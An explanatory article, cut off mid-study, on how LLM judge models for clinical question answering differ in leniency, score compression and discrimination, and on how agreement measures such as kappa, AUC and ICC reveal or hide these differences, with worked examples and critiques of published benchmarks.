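# Choosing an LLM as automatic judge for clinical question answering: how judge models differ in score range and discrimination

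## What a judge model does and how its scoring is described

A judge model is a language model that scores answers written by another language model or a person. In medicine these are mostly prose replies to clinical questions from patients or doctors, such as whether a cough needs an antibiotic or which drug to stop before surgery. Developers and researchers want to evaluate replies to thousands of questions for every new version of a system, and physicians do not have time to read them all, so a second model scores them. This is usually called "LLM-as-a-judge", where LLM stands for large language model. The practice is new in medicine. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies that use it, with 7 from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

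Judge models can score the same answers differently even when given the same instructions. One model may score consistently a point lower than another, give nearly every answer a 4, or assign scores that have little to do with quality. A simple conversion can correct scores that are consistently too low, but nothing can correct scores that are unrelated to quality. The measures below differ a good deal in whether they reveal this last problem.

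### Why free-text answers need a judge

A multiple-choice exam needs no judge, because a program can compare a model's answers with the answer key. Free-text answers can't be checked this way, because many differently worded replies can be right, and a reply can name the right diagnosis but omit the warning sign that should send the patient to hospital. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. This is unreliable in medicine, where "stop the warfarin" and "do not stop the warfarin" share almost every word but mean opposite things.

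Physicians read for meaning, and their reading remains the standard, but it is slow. *Artificial Authority*, a Mayo Clinic review by Genovese, Hegstrom and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment on summaries of patient records in which physicians took about ten minutes per summary and the judge took 22 seconds. In another, clinicians spent 1,618 hours checking 13,290 statements about hospital stays against the patients' records, or about seven minutes per statement. For medical question answering, one team reported that a judge cut the evaluation from about six hours of clinician effort to about 35 minutes. These time savings are a reason to want a judge, but they are not evidence that its marks are accurate.

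### What the judge receives and what it returns

For each answer to be scored, called the candidate answer, an evaluation program assembles a prompt for the judge model. The prompt contains instructions, the clinical question and the candidate answer. It usually also contains a reference answer written by an expert for comparison, or a rubric that describes what a good answer contains and how to award marks. Some teams add clinical guidelines, drug references or extracts from the patient's record. The judge model then generates a reply, and the evaluation program extracts the mark from it.

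A judge model's scores depend heavily on the wording of its instructions. Genovese and colleagues describe a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o that scored medical answers from 0 to 3 on qualities such as accuracy, completeness and relevance. With the first prompt, its scores differed from a human reviewer's by an average of 1.20 points. Adding examples scored by experts reduced the difference to 0.94, and detailed scoring guidelines reduced it to 0.62. The model was the same throughout, so any finding about GPT-4o as a judge is specific to the prompt used.

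Judges return their verdicts in three formats: a score for each answer, a choice between two answers, or a pass or fail.

When a judge model scores answers individually, it rates each one on a scale, such as 1 to 5 for accuracy, without seeing any competing answer. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) compares this to grading an essay against a rubric. Evaluators can average the scores, compare them across systems, or set a minimum. These uses assume that a 4 means the same thing whichever judge gives it, but its meaning often differs between judge models.

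In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two answers to the same question and names the better one. It doesn't score them on a scale, so it cannot be too strict or too mild. The verdict is only relative, so the judge still picks one answer as better when both are dangerous. The number of comparisons also grows quickly, since ten answers to one question make 45 pairs.

In pass-or-fail scoring, the judge gives a yes-or-no verdict on either the whole answer or a single rubric criterion, which is a statement that the answer either meets or does not meet. When there are many criteria, the met-rate, which is the share of criteria the judge marks as met, serves as an average score. A judge whose met-rate is much higher than that of physicians on the same answers is marking too generously.

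Of the 49 healthcare studies that Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed, 42 judged answers one at a time and 7 compared them in pairs. The 42 include studies that used pass-or-fail labels as well as those that used graded marks.

### HealthBench, an example of physician-written criteria

Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark with a large set of rubric criteria, in 2025. It consists of 5,000 health conversations, each ending where a model has to reply. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the physicians had practised in 60 countries and that the conversations fall into seven themes, including emergency referrals, answering under uncertainty and asking for missing context.

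Each criterion carries between −10 and 10 points. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, quote two: "States that antibiotics do not treat viral infections" adds 7 points, and "Recommends a double-dose of warfarin after missing a dose" subtracts 8. They put HealthBench questions to Google and used the AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above the search results, as the candidate answers. For each criterion, they sent GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, a separate request containing the question, the overview and the criterion, and the model replied whether the overview met it. In total, it judged 41,180 criteria across 3,474 overviews.

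The score of an answer is the sum of the points for the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have reached. Suppose a rubric has criteria worth 7, 5 and 3 points, and one worth −8 for harmful advice. The highest possible total is 15. An answer that meets the 7-point and 5-point criteria scores 12/15, or 0.80. If the judge also finds harmful advice in it, the score drops to 4/15, or 0.27, so one yes-or-no verdict can decide whether an answer looks good or poor.

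Most HealthBench criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 recur across many. For these 34, HealthBench also includes physicians' verdicts on model answers, which were used to check GPT-4.1 as a grader. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, count 60,896 such verdicts from 186 physicians. The physicians marked the criterion as met in 77% of them, an imbalance that affects how agreement should be measured.

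### Eight answers and three judges

In this invented example, a physician scores eight answers to clinical questions from 1 (dangerous or useless) to 5 (excellent), and three judge models score the same answers on the same scale.

| Answer | Physician | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
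| 6 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 2 |

**Leniency** is how far a judge's average score is above the physician average on the same answers. A judge that averages below the physicians is strict. The physician average here is 3.0. Judge A averages 2.25, so it is strict by 0.75 points. Judge B averages 4.0, so it is lenient by 1 point. Judge C averages 3.0, so it is neither lenient nor strict.

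Educational researchers call the same property severity in human examiners. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured it for 12 judge models on Portuguese school essays marked from 0 to 1000. The harshest and mildest judges differed by 219 points. Yet their correlations with the human marks, like those of the other judges, all fell between .47 and .56, so comparing only correlations would have made the judges look nearly equivalent.

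**Spread** is how much of the scale a judge uses. The simplest measure is the range, and the more common one is the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of a score from the judge's own average. It is calculated as the square root of the mean squared distance from that average. The physician's squared distances add up to 18, their mean is 2.25, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Judge A's standard deviation is 1.2. Judges B and C both have 0.71 and use only three of the five points on the scale. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes the same pattern in two judges with identical 5-point instructions, where one may give every score from 1 to 5 and the other only 3, 4 and 5.

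**Score compression** means that a judge's scores have a much narrower spread than the physicians' and fall mostly in one part of the scale. Judge B's scores cluster at the top and judge C's in the middle. *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (2026) notes that several studies have found language models avoiding extreme ratings and pulling scores toward the centre. This matters in clinical work because the answers that the physician gave a 1 are the ones that could hurt somebody, and judge B gives them a 3, which most readers would take to mean "adequate".

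### Discrimination

Leniency and spread describe how a judge uses the scale. **Discrimination** is how well its scores separate the answers that physicians accept from those they reject. The usual measure is the **AUC** (area under the curve), which is the chance that the judge scores a randomly chosen accepted answer above a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing achieves.

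If a physician's score of 4 or 5 makes an answer acceptable, then answers 6, 7 and 8 are good, the other five are bad, and there are 15 pairs of one good and one bad answer. Judge A scores the good answer higher in all 15 pairs, so its AUC is 1.0. Judge B scores the good answer higher in 12 pairs and ties in the other three, because it gave a 4 to answer 6 and also to answers 3, 4 and 5. Each tie counts as half, so its AUC is 13.5 out of 15, or 0.90. Judge C scores the good answer higher in 5 pairs, ties in 5 and scores it lower in 5, so its AUC is 7.5 out of 15, or 0.50. B and C have the same spread of scores, but B distinguishes good answers from bad ones fairly well, while C does no better than chance.

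The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a point to every score does not change it. This makes it useful for distinguishing a judge whose scores can be corrected from one whose scores cannot. Judge A is strict, but it orders the answers correctly. Lowering its pass mark from 4 to 3 would make it pass exactly the three answers that the physician accepts. Adding one point to all of its scores would make them match the physician's on six of the eight answers. Calibration does this more carefully, using a sample of physician-scored answers to convert a judge's raw scores to the physicians' scale.

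Rescaling can only partly correct compression. Stretching judge B's scale can turn its 3s back into 1s, but it cannot separate the tied answers, because judge B gave a 4 to answers that the physician scored 2, 3 and 4. Rescaling cannot correct judge C's scores, because judge C gave the same score to answers that the physician rated very differently. It gave a 4 to one answer that he scored 1 and another that he scored 5, and a 2 to answers that he scored 2 and 5.

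### Exact matches, kappa and macro-F1

Many studies report a simpler measure, the share of answers to which the judge and the physician give the same score. Judge A matches the physician on 2 of the 8 answers, judge B on 3 and judge C on 3. Judge C, which scores by coin toss, therefore does better on this measure than judge A, which ranks every answer correctly. Judge A has few matches because it scores nearly every answer one point too low, while judge C's scores stay near the middle of the scale and sometimes match the physician's by chance.

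**Kappa** is a measure of agreement with the luck taken out. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work it through on two obstetricians who each classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree on 17, which is 0.85. One of them calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If both had assigned their labels at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on abnormal in 0.30 × 0.45 of the cases and on normal in 0.70 × 0.55, together 0.52. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible beyond chance:

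kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.69

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues suggest interpreting kappa in terms of disagreement. For example, a kappa of 0.69 means the two obstetricians disagree 31% as often as expected by chance.

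Raw agreement can be much higher than kappa when one label is much more common than the other. Agnoli and colleagues compared an automatic check of web pages with human coders. On one criterion the two agreed on 86% of the pages, but kappa was only 0.26 because most pages had the feature and raters would have agreed often by chance. Among the medical judge studies that Li, Li and colleagues reviewed, one reported 80% raw agreement with experts and a kappa of 0.59 on the same data. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a general benchmark of choices between chatbot answers. The judge with the highest kappa, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human choice 85% of the time and had a kappa of 0.51. Some of that gap instead arises because the match rate leaves out pairs that the human raters called a tie.

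Plain kappa does not help much in the eight-answer example because it treats every miss alike, so a 4 in place of a 5 counts as much as a 2 in place of a 5. Chance agreement happens to be 0.19 for all three judges, and kappa is 0.08 for A and 0.23 for both B and C.

**Weighted kappa** corrects this for graded scales by penalizing larger misses more. In the common quadratic form, the penalty is the square of the difference, so a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss. To calculate it, divide the average squared difference between judge and physician by the average expected if their scores were paired at random, then subtract the result from 1. This gives 1 − 0.75/4.25 = 0.82 for judge A, 1 − 1.75/3.75 = 0.53 for B, and 1 − 3.0/2.75 = −0.09 for C, which puts the judges in a sensible order. Weighted kappa still penalizes leniency and strictness, though. Judge A would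 reach 0.93 if one point were added to all its scores. What counts as a good value depends on the people in the comparison. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), which validates a judge in a different field, compares the judge's kappa with the kappas between pairs of human experts, as is also ordinary practice in medicine.

Medical papers often score yes-or-no verdicts with **macro-F1**. The F1 score for "met" is twice the number of criteria that both judge and physician mark as met, divided by the judge's count of "met" plus the physician's count. It runs from 0 to 1, and Vanbelle and colleagues note that it is identical to the proportion of positive agreement used in medical statistics. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the matching score for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. On HealthBench, a judge that replied "met"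 to everything would match 77% of the physicians' verdicts, but its macro-F1 would be only about 0.44, because its F1 score would be 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

### Rank correlation and intraclass correlation

**Spearman rank correlation** measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the answers. It replaces each rater's scores with ranks and correlates the two sets of ranks, giving 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. It is 0.98 for judge A, 0.94 for B and −0.12 for C. Like the AUC, it does not measure leniency. A judge that is strict by a constant amount can correlate highly with human graders even though its scores are far from theirs, so the German legal benchmark *BenGER* (2026) also reports the average size of the judge's errors.

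Comparing agreement on order with agreement on level can also show why judges disagree. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three judge models score the same 200 samples for each quality it measured. It compared the judges' rank correlation with Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure related to kappa that works for several raters and for graded scores. If the judges had only used different parts of the scale, alpha would have been low and the rank correlation high. Both were low on the qualities where the judges disagreed, so the disagreement was about which samples were better.

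**Intraclass correlation** (ICC), a common measure in clinical research, is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between the things scored, rather than from the raters and noise. A value below 0.5 means that the unwanted variation is larger than the real differences. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the absolute-agreement form, which counts a constant shift between raters as unwanted variation, and the consistency form, which does not. A consistency value clearly above the agreement value is a sign of a systematic shift, as with judge A (0.95 for consistency and 0.84 for agreement) and judge B (0.73 and 0.57). Judge C has about −0.1 on both, and an ICC at or below zero means that the scores carry no shared information about the answers. If a study doesn't specify which form it used, readers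 can't tell whether its ICC counts differences in leniency as unwanted variation.

| Measure | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score (physician: 3.0) | 2.25 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Standard deviation (physician: 1.5) | 1.2 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Exact matches | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Kappa | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Weighted kappa | 0.82 | 0.53 | −0.09 |
| AUC | 1.0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.98 | 0.94 | −0.12 |
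| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.84 | 0.57 | −0.11 |
| ICC, consistency | 0.95 | 0.73 | −0.09 |

Judge C is useless, even though its mean is right and it does better than judge A on exact matches and plain kappa. Without a physician's scores, an evaluator would find nothing suspicious in C's mean or standard deviation. Comparing the three judges' scores would single C out, because the rank correlation is 0.88 between A and B, 0 between A and C, and −0.25 between B and C. But the evaluator would still need a physician's scores to establish that C is the poor judge, since A and B could agree by making the same mistakes.

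## How far physicians agree when they mark the same answers

The standard for a judge model is how often physicians agree with each other, which varies a great deal from task to task. If a judge gives the same verdict as a physician 75% of the time, and two physicians who mark the same answers also match 75% of the time, the judge does about as well as a second physician would. The same 75% would be poor on a task where physicians match each other 95% of the time.

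### Where physicians disagree in HealthBench

Borgohain and Mariathas used HealthBench's physician verdicts to find out where disagreement comes from. Each of their 29,511 cases pairs one model answer with one criterion, and 94% of them have verdicts from exactly two physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because they marked 77% of criteria as met, two of them would agree about 65% of the time by chance, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.36.

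In a linear mixed model, which divides the variation in the verdicts among its sources, the identity of the physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance and the identity of the criterion for 15.8%, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. Neither accounted for the remaining 81.8%. The small physician share means that few physicians are consistently strict or lenient. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

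The 81.8% includes real differences between answers, some of which meet a criterion while others do not, because the model used by Borgohain and Mariathas has no term for the case. They interpret it all as noise in judgment, partly a physician's reaction to a particular answer and partly chance variation from day to day, which overstates the noise. For yes-or-no verdicts, the variance within a case is half the rate at which pairs of physicians disagree, or 0.11 out of a total variance of 0.18. Roughly 60% of all the variance is therefore disagreement over the same answer, and roughly a fifth is real difference between answers marked on the same criterion.

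It is hard to predict which cases will split physicians. Disagreement rates did not differ significantly between any of the 300 pairs of medical specialties, and a model that used word counts and similar features reached an AUC of 0.58. Physicians agreed on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between, but this is partly automatic, because the same verdicts define both answer quality and disagreement. When a separate group of physicians had tagged a question as ambiguous or lacking context, the disagreement rate was 28.0%, compared with 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty and 13.4% for questions where the medicine itself is uncertain. However, these tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

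No HealthBench physician marked the same case twice, so nobody knows how often they would disagree with their own earlier verdicts, but it could be often. Borgohain and Mariathas cite Jackson and colleagues (2017), who showed pathologists the same breast biopsies twice and found that, for one borderline diagnosis, they repeated their own reading only 53% of the time.

### The highest score a faultless judge could reach

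HealthBench physicians agree with one another at a macro-F1 of 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 grader reached 0.709 against the physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this figure mostly reflects disagreement among the physicians, which caps any judge's score, rather than a weakness of the grader.

The cap is easiest to see with simple agreement. Suppose that every criterion has a right label and that each physician independently gives it 87% of the time. Two physicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

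0.87 × 0.87 + 0.13 × 0.13 = 0.757 + 0.017 = 0.774

This is very close to the agreement in HealthBench. A judge that always gives the right label agrees with a physician whenever the physician is right, which is 87% of the time. Agreement could be higher only if the judge made the same mistakes as the physician. A judge as accurate as the physicians, but with independent errors, would agree with each of them 77% of the time.

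Under the same assumptions and HealthBench's 77% met-rate, macro-F1 would be about 0.68 between two physicians and about 0.78 for a faultless judge. The grader scores 0.709. Borgohain and Mariathas are therefore right that the grader does about as well as a second physician, but disagreement between physicians explains only part of its shortfall, and a better judge could gain roughly 0.07. These figures are rough because real cases differ in difficulty and physicians may err more in one direction than the other.

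The 87% is an assumption, but there is a limit on how much higher it could be. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the average accuracy of a large group of raters cannot be much above the square root of their average agreement, as long as one rater being right doesn't make another less likely to be right. This is because two raters agree at least as often as they are both right, which is at least the product of their accuracies. For HealthBench, the square root is √0.775, or 0.88. The proof sets no lower limit, so physicians could be much less accurate than this.

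Using the majority vote of several physicians raises the cap on a judge's agreement. If three physicians are each right 87% of the time, their majority is right 95% of the time, and a faultless judge would match it that often. Comparing a judge's agreement with a majority vote to the agreement between two individual physicians is therefore misleading. HealthBench usually has no majority to use, because a split between two physicians is a tie, and any verdict on a tie matches one of them.

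Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, tested this kind of coin-toss reasoning on chest X-rays. Five radiologists set the reference label by majority, and three others read the same images. The three matched the majority 95% of the time when the five all agreed, and 63% of the time when the five split three to two, close to the 60% that the coin-toss model predicts for such splits. On devices visible in the X-ray, the radiologists' F1 score fell from 0.98 on clear images to 0.72 on contested ones. The AI models stayed at about 0.76, far below the radiologists on clear images and slightly above them on contested ones. A mediocre judge could likewise seem as good as a physician if many of the answers in its test are contested. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting results separately by how far the experts agreed.

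### How the marking task changes agreement

Agreement depends on what physicians have to decide. In *SycoEval-EM* (2026), two clinicians read 95 simulated emergency-care conversations and marked whether the model had given in to the patient. Their kappa was 0.936. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) wrote criteria for questions about laboratory reports and linked every medical claim to a passage in a source. Three physicians marked 1,296 of these criteria. Each physician was compared with a reference built from the other two, with a fourth physician settling splits. The average macro-F1 was 0.904 and the average kappa was 0.810. The figure was 0.962 for criteria about calculations and 0.801 for criteria about whether the answer applied the evidence correctly to the patient.

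Precise criteria probably account for some of the difference from HealthBench, but the comparison is also affected by two other differences. A reference built from two or three physicians is steadier than a single physician, and a single model wrote all of the marked answers. Agreement also varied with the model that wrote the answers in *ClinConsensus*, where two separate groups of physicians marked the same 2,750 answers from 11 models. Macro-F1 between the groups was 0.837 on answers from DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.706 on answers from Kimi K2.5. The answers that divided the groups were often plausible overall but left out a drug restriction or an emergency threshold, so the physicians had to decide whether to give credit. Answers from one model may therefore be harder or easier to judge than the answers from another model on which a judge was validated.

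Physicians' agreement also depends on whether they mark whole answers or single sentences. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025) collected three answers to each of 100 questions from real patients, one from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Three physicians from a group of six marked each of the 300 answers for correctness, relevance and whether it communicated risks. They marked some answers as a whole and others one sentence at a time, up to six sentences per answer. The study compared the sentence ratings individually and also combined them into a pass or fail for the whole answer.

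| Quality | Kappa, whole answer | Kappa, sentence by sentence (two scorings) |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 and 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 and 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 and 0.27 |

Physicians agreed more on correctness when they marked individual sentences, probably because they could check one claim at a time. They agreed less on relevance, since a sentence may be relevant only because of the sentences around it. Agreement on risks was low with either method, because physicians think of different warnings that an answer should have included.

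The high kappa values for correctness need some caution because Bologna and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which assumes that a guessing rater would use every label equally often. Nearly all the text was rated correct, with average sentence-level ratings between 0.93 and 0.99 out of 1. If two raters each marked a random 95% of answers as correct, they would agree on 90.5% of them by chance, and Randolph's kappa on a two-label scale would be 0.81.

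Scores also depended on whether raters marked whole answers or individual sentences. The physician-written answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when marked whole and 0.99 when marked by sentence, while GPT-4's averaged 0.92 and 0.98. The physicians' answers were the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters who mark whole answers mistake length for quality. The researchers also had GPT-4o mark the answers with the same instructions. It matched the experts about as well as they matched one another on correctness and relevance, but sentence-level instructions did not consistently improve its agreement with them.

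### A strict physician and a lenient one

A judge can agree with physicians by adopting one physician's standard. In *Compositional Reasoning Depth Predicts Clinical AI Failure*, Basu (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge models' answers to questions about patients' health records. Two physicians marked 100 of the answers as correct or incorrect. The lenient physician accepted an answer if its core matched the reference answer, while the strict one required complete agreement in substance. Kappa between them was 0.559.

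The judge's kappa was 0.957 with the strict physician and 0.572 with the lenient one. It passed 14% of the answers, the strict physician 13% and the lenient physician 26%. The judge could therefore seem nearly perfect or mediocre, depending on which physician's kappa a paper reported. The lenient physician passed 13 answers that both the judge and the strict physician failed, mostly because they disagreed about how much credit a partial answer deserves. In one case, a model gave one of five required cancer screening recommendations. The lenient physician gave it credit as partially correct, while the strict physician and the judge failed it because the other four were missing.

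Basu treats the strict standard as the right one for a study that looks for model failures. That is reasonable, but readers need to know that the judge applies it. In a second check, three physicians marked 79 answers. Kappa was 0.566 among the physicians and 0.911 between the judge and their majority. Some of that gap arises because a majority is a steadier reference than a single physician.

How lenient a judge model looks also depends on which physician it is compared with. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, deleted the second half of the user's last message in HealthBench conversations and asked whether models' replies acknowledged that information was missing. Two independent clinicians marked the same 50 replies. One accepted 52% and the other 70%, with a kappa of 0.47. Grok 4.3, one of four judges, accepted 66%, which made it 14 points more lenient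 than the first clinician and 4 points stricter than the second. With only 50 replies, the 4-point difference could be chance. GPT-5.5 accepted 84%, more than either clinician.

### When judges agree with each other more than experts do

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A Supervised Fine-Tuned Large Language Model for Lifestyle Management*, built a model that advises men with prostate cancer on matters such as diet and exercise. Three experts with at least ten years of experience in the disease and two judge models, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-R1, scored 50 answers from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and agreement with the evidence. The intraclass correlation was between 0.332 and 0.431 for pairs of experts, 0.689 between the two judge models, and 0.474 between the experts and the judge models.

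The difference between judges and experts is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The judges' Spearman rank correlation was 0.506, within the expert pairs' range of 0.380 to 0.511. Jiang and colleagues describe their ICC as the version for the average of several raters. For two raters whose scores have the same spread, this version can be calculated from their Pearson correlation, and the judges' correlation of 0.527 gives the published 0.69. The experts' correlations would give 0.57 to 0.64, well above the published values. Either some experts used much more of the scale than others, or Jiang and colleagues calculated a different version of the ICC for them.

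Pooling scores for the five qualities can also inflate agreement. In the main evaluation of 2,500 questions, Qwen3-Max gave the new model's answers an average of about 2.9 for relevance and 4.6 for empathy. If two raters both score relevance low and empathy high, their pooled scores will correlate even if they disagree about which answers are better.

Even if the two judges really did agree with each other more than the experts did, that would not show that the judges are right. The judges worked from the same instructions and the same extracts from the literature, while the experts saw only the questions and answers. Models trained on similar text may also favour the same style of answer or miss the same errors. In Afrasyab's data, all four judges accepted 31 of the replies, but the stricter clinician accepted only 74% of those and the more lenient one 84%.

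### Errors that physicians share

The same objection applies to physicians. Suppose one criterion in ten misleads every physician in the same way, and on the other nine each physician is independently right 85% of the time. Two physicians still agree about 77% of the time, as in the earlier calculation. A judge that makes no mistakes also agrees with each physician only about 77% of the time, while a judge that makes only the physicians' shared mistakes agrees about 87% of the time. Choosing the judge that agrees more with physicians would therefore mean choosing the worse one. It is impossible to tell from the physicians' marks alone whether they share errors in this way or make them independently.

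The marks also don't show which physician is right when two disagree. A third physician would break the tie, but a different third physician might break it the other way. In Basu's study, whether an answer that gives one of five screening recommendations should pass depends on what the answer is for, and a patient who relies on it alone needs all five. Settling a dispute about medical fact takes outside evidence, such as the source passages that Zhao and colleagues attached to their criteria or a record of what happened to the patient.

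## Several judges scoring the same answers, without physicians

Some studies give the same answers and instructions to several judge models without having physicians score the answers. This isolates the effect of the judge and costs little. When the judges disagree, the size of the disagreement sets a minimum on their errors. If two judges' averages for the same answers differ by 18 points, at least one is 9 or more points from the average physicians would have given. If they give opposite yes-or-no verdicts on 10% of answers, one is wrong each time, so their error rates add up to at least 10%. Agreement doesn't show that the judges are accurate, because they can make the same mistakes. Frontier judge models also differ in their averages on cases that physicians have scored, but those scores show which judge is closer to the physicians.

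### How PsychiatryBench chose its judge

*PsychiatryBench* (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 5,188 questions from psychiatry textbooks and casebooks. For the open-ended questions, a judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for similarity to the textbook's answer. Three candidate judges each scored five models' answers to a set of diagnosis questions: LearnLM, which Google tuned for teaching, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The preprint (Fouda, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) gives the average scores, and the last three rows below follow from them.

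| Answers by | LearnLM | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.0 | 74.0 | 52.8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 70.7 | 77.4 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 2 Pro | 72.3 | 77.8 | 60.7 |
| Gemini 2 Thinking | 72.0 | 77.2 | 58.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 72.7 | 76.3 | 56.4 |
| Average | 69.7 | 76.5 | 58.0 |
| Highest minus lowest | 11.7 | 3.8 | 8.6 |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |

Llama was the most lenient judge, with an average score 18.5 points above GPT-4o mini's. That is about the gap between the best and worst of the 15 models on diagnosis in the final benchmark (89.9 and 70.8).

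Fouda and colleagues chose Llama because, in their view, it told the answering models apart with "higher discernment". Its scores suggest the opposite, since they differed by at most 3.8 points across the five models, the narrowest spread of the three judges. A wide spread would not prove good discrimination either, because a judge can spread its scores for bad reasons. Most of LearnLM's range comes from its low score for DeepSeek-R1, and its scores for the other four models were within 2 points of one another.

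The judges also ranked the models differently. All three put DeepSeek-R1 last, and Llama and GPT-4o mini gave nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.9. LearnLM put QwQ-32B first, while the other two put it fourth, and its rank correlation was 0.3 with Llama and 0.1 with GPT-4o mini. In the final benchmark, however, the Llama judge scored DeepSeek-R1 above DeepSeek Chat on diagnosis, 84.2 to 82.7, perhaps because the questions or the instructions had changed. These figures come from averages over many answers, so they cannot show how widely each judge spread its scores on individual answers or whether better answers got higher scores.

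Fouda and colleagues compared two prompts for the judge, one written by GPT-4.5 and one by Gemini 2.0 Pro. The GPT-4.5 prompt divides the 100 points into 40 for the main diagnosis, 30 for the alternative diagnoses and 30 for the reasoning. The Gemini prompt describes what an answer worth 0, 50, 75, 90 or 100 looks like and adds two scored examples. They chose the Gemini prompt because they found its scores more consistent.

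In their preprint, Fouda and colleagues measured consistency by counting how many of 66 samples received exactly the same score from two judges. With a prompt that included examples, LearnLM matched DeepSeek-R1 on 62 samples and Llama on 59. With the prompt written by GPT-4.5, it matched them on 41 and 12. This measure favours any prompt that steers judges towards a few round numbers, since two judges that mostly choose between 75 and 90 will often match by chance. A fourth judge, a GPT model, never matched any of the other three with the example prompt, but Fouda and colleagues still took the agreement among those three as a sign of a good prompt.

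One of the two examples in the Gemini prompt also contradicts the prompt's own scale. Its reference answer lists delirium, substance intoxication, withdrawal delirium and intellectual disability. The candidate answer is Alzheimer's disease, with three other dementias as alternatives. The two answers share no diagnosis, so the candidate should score 0 on the scale, but the example gives it 75. A judge that followed this example would score wrong diagnoses too high. The templates for the individual tasks include the scale but not the examples, so it is unclear whether this error affected the published results.

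The scores can also be too low, because they measure resemblance to a textbook passage. In one sample case, a 12-year-old boy has obsessive symptoms and a tic two months after a streptococcal throat infection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 named PANDAS, a childhood disorder that follows such infections, as the most likely diagnosis. The judge gave the answer a score of 30, because the textbook passage lists PANDAS among many medical causes of anxiety, most of which do not fit the boy.

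Psychiatrists selected and annotated the benchmark's questions, but there is no sign that they checked the choice of judge. The preprint describes Llama's scores as consistent with expert review but gives no expert scores to support this. In the published version, Fouda and colleagues acknowledge that a panel of psychiatrists still needs to validate the scoring, and that using Llama as judge is circular because it is also one of the 15 models tested.

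### Two judges and 40 vascular cases

Dinc and Ardic (2026) studied disagreement between judges in *Systematic Scoring Differences in Large Language Model–Based Clinical Benchmarking Reveal Evaluator-Dependent Divergence*. They wrote 40 invented cases in endovascular medicine, which treats blood vessels from the inside with devices such as stents. Four models each answered all 40 cases in a single chat session. Two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, then scored every answer from 0 to 2 on six criteria: agreement with guidelines, fit to the patient's anatomy, recognition of contraindications, quality of reasoning, absence of factual errors, and reflection on uncertainty and alternatives. The maximum was 12 points per case and 480 per model. Dinc and Ardic deliberately left out human scores because they were not studying the judges' accuracy.

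| Answers by | Claude's score | GPT-4o's score | GPT-4o minus Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 455 | 409 | −46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 441 | 446 | +5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 431 | 273 | −158 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 270 | 301 | +31 |

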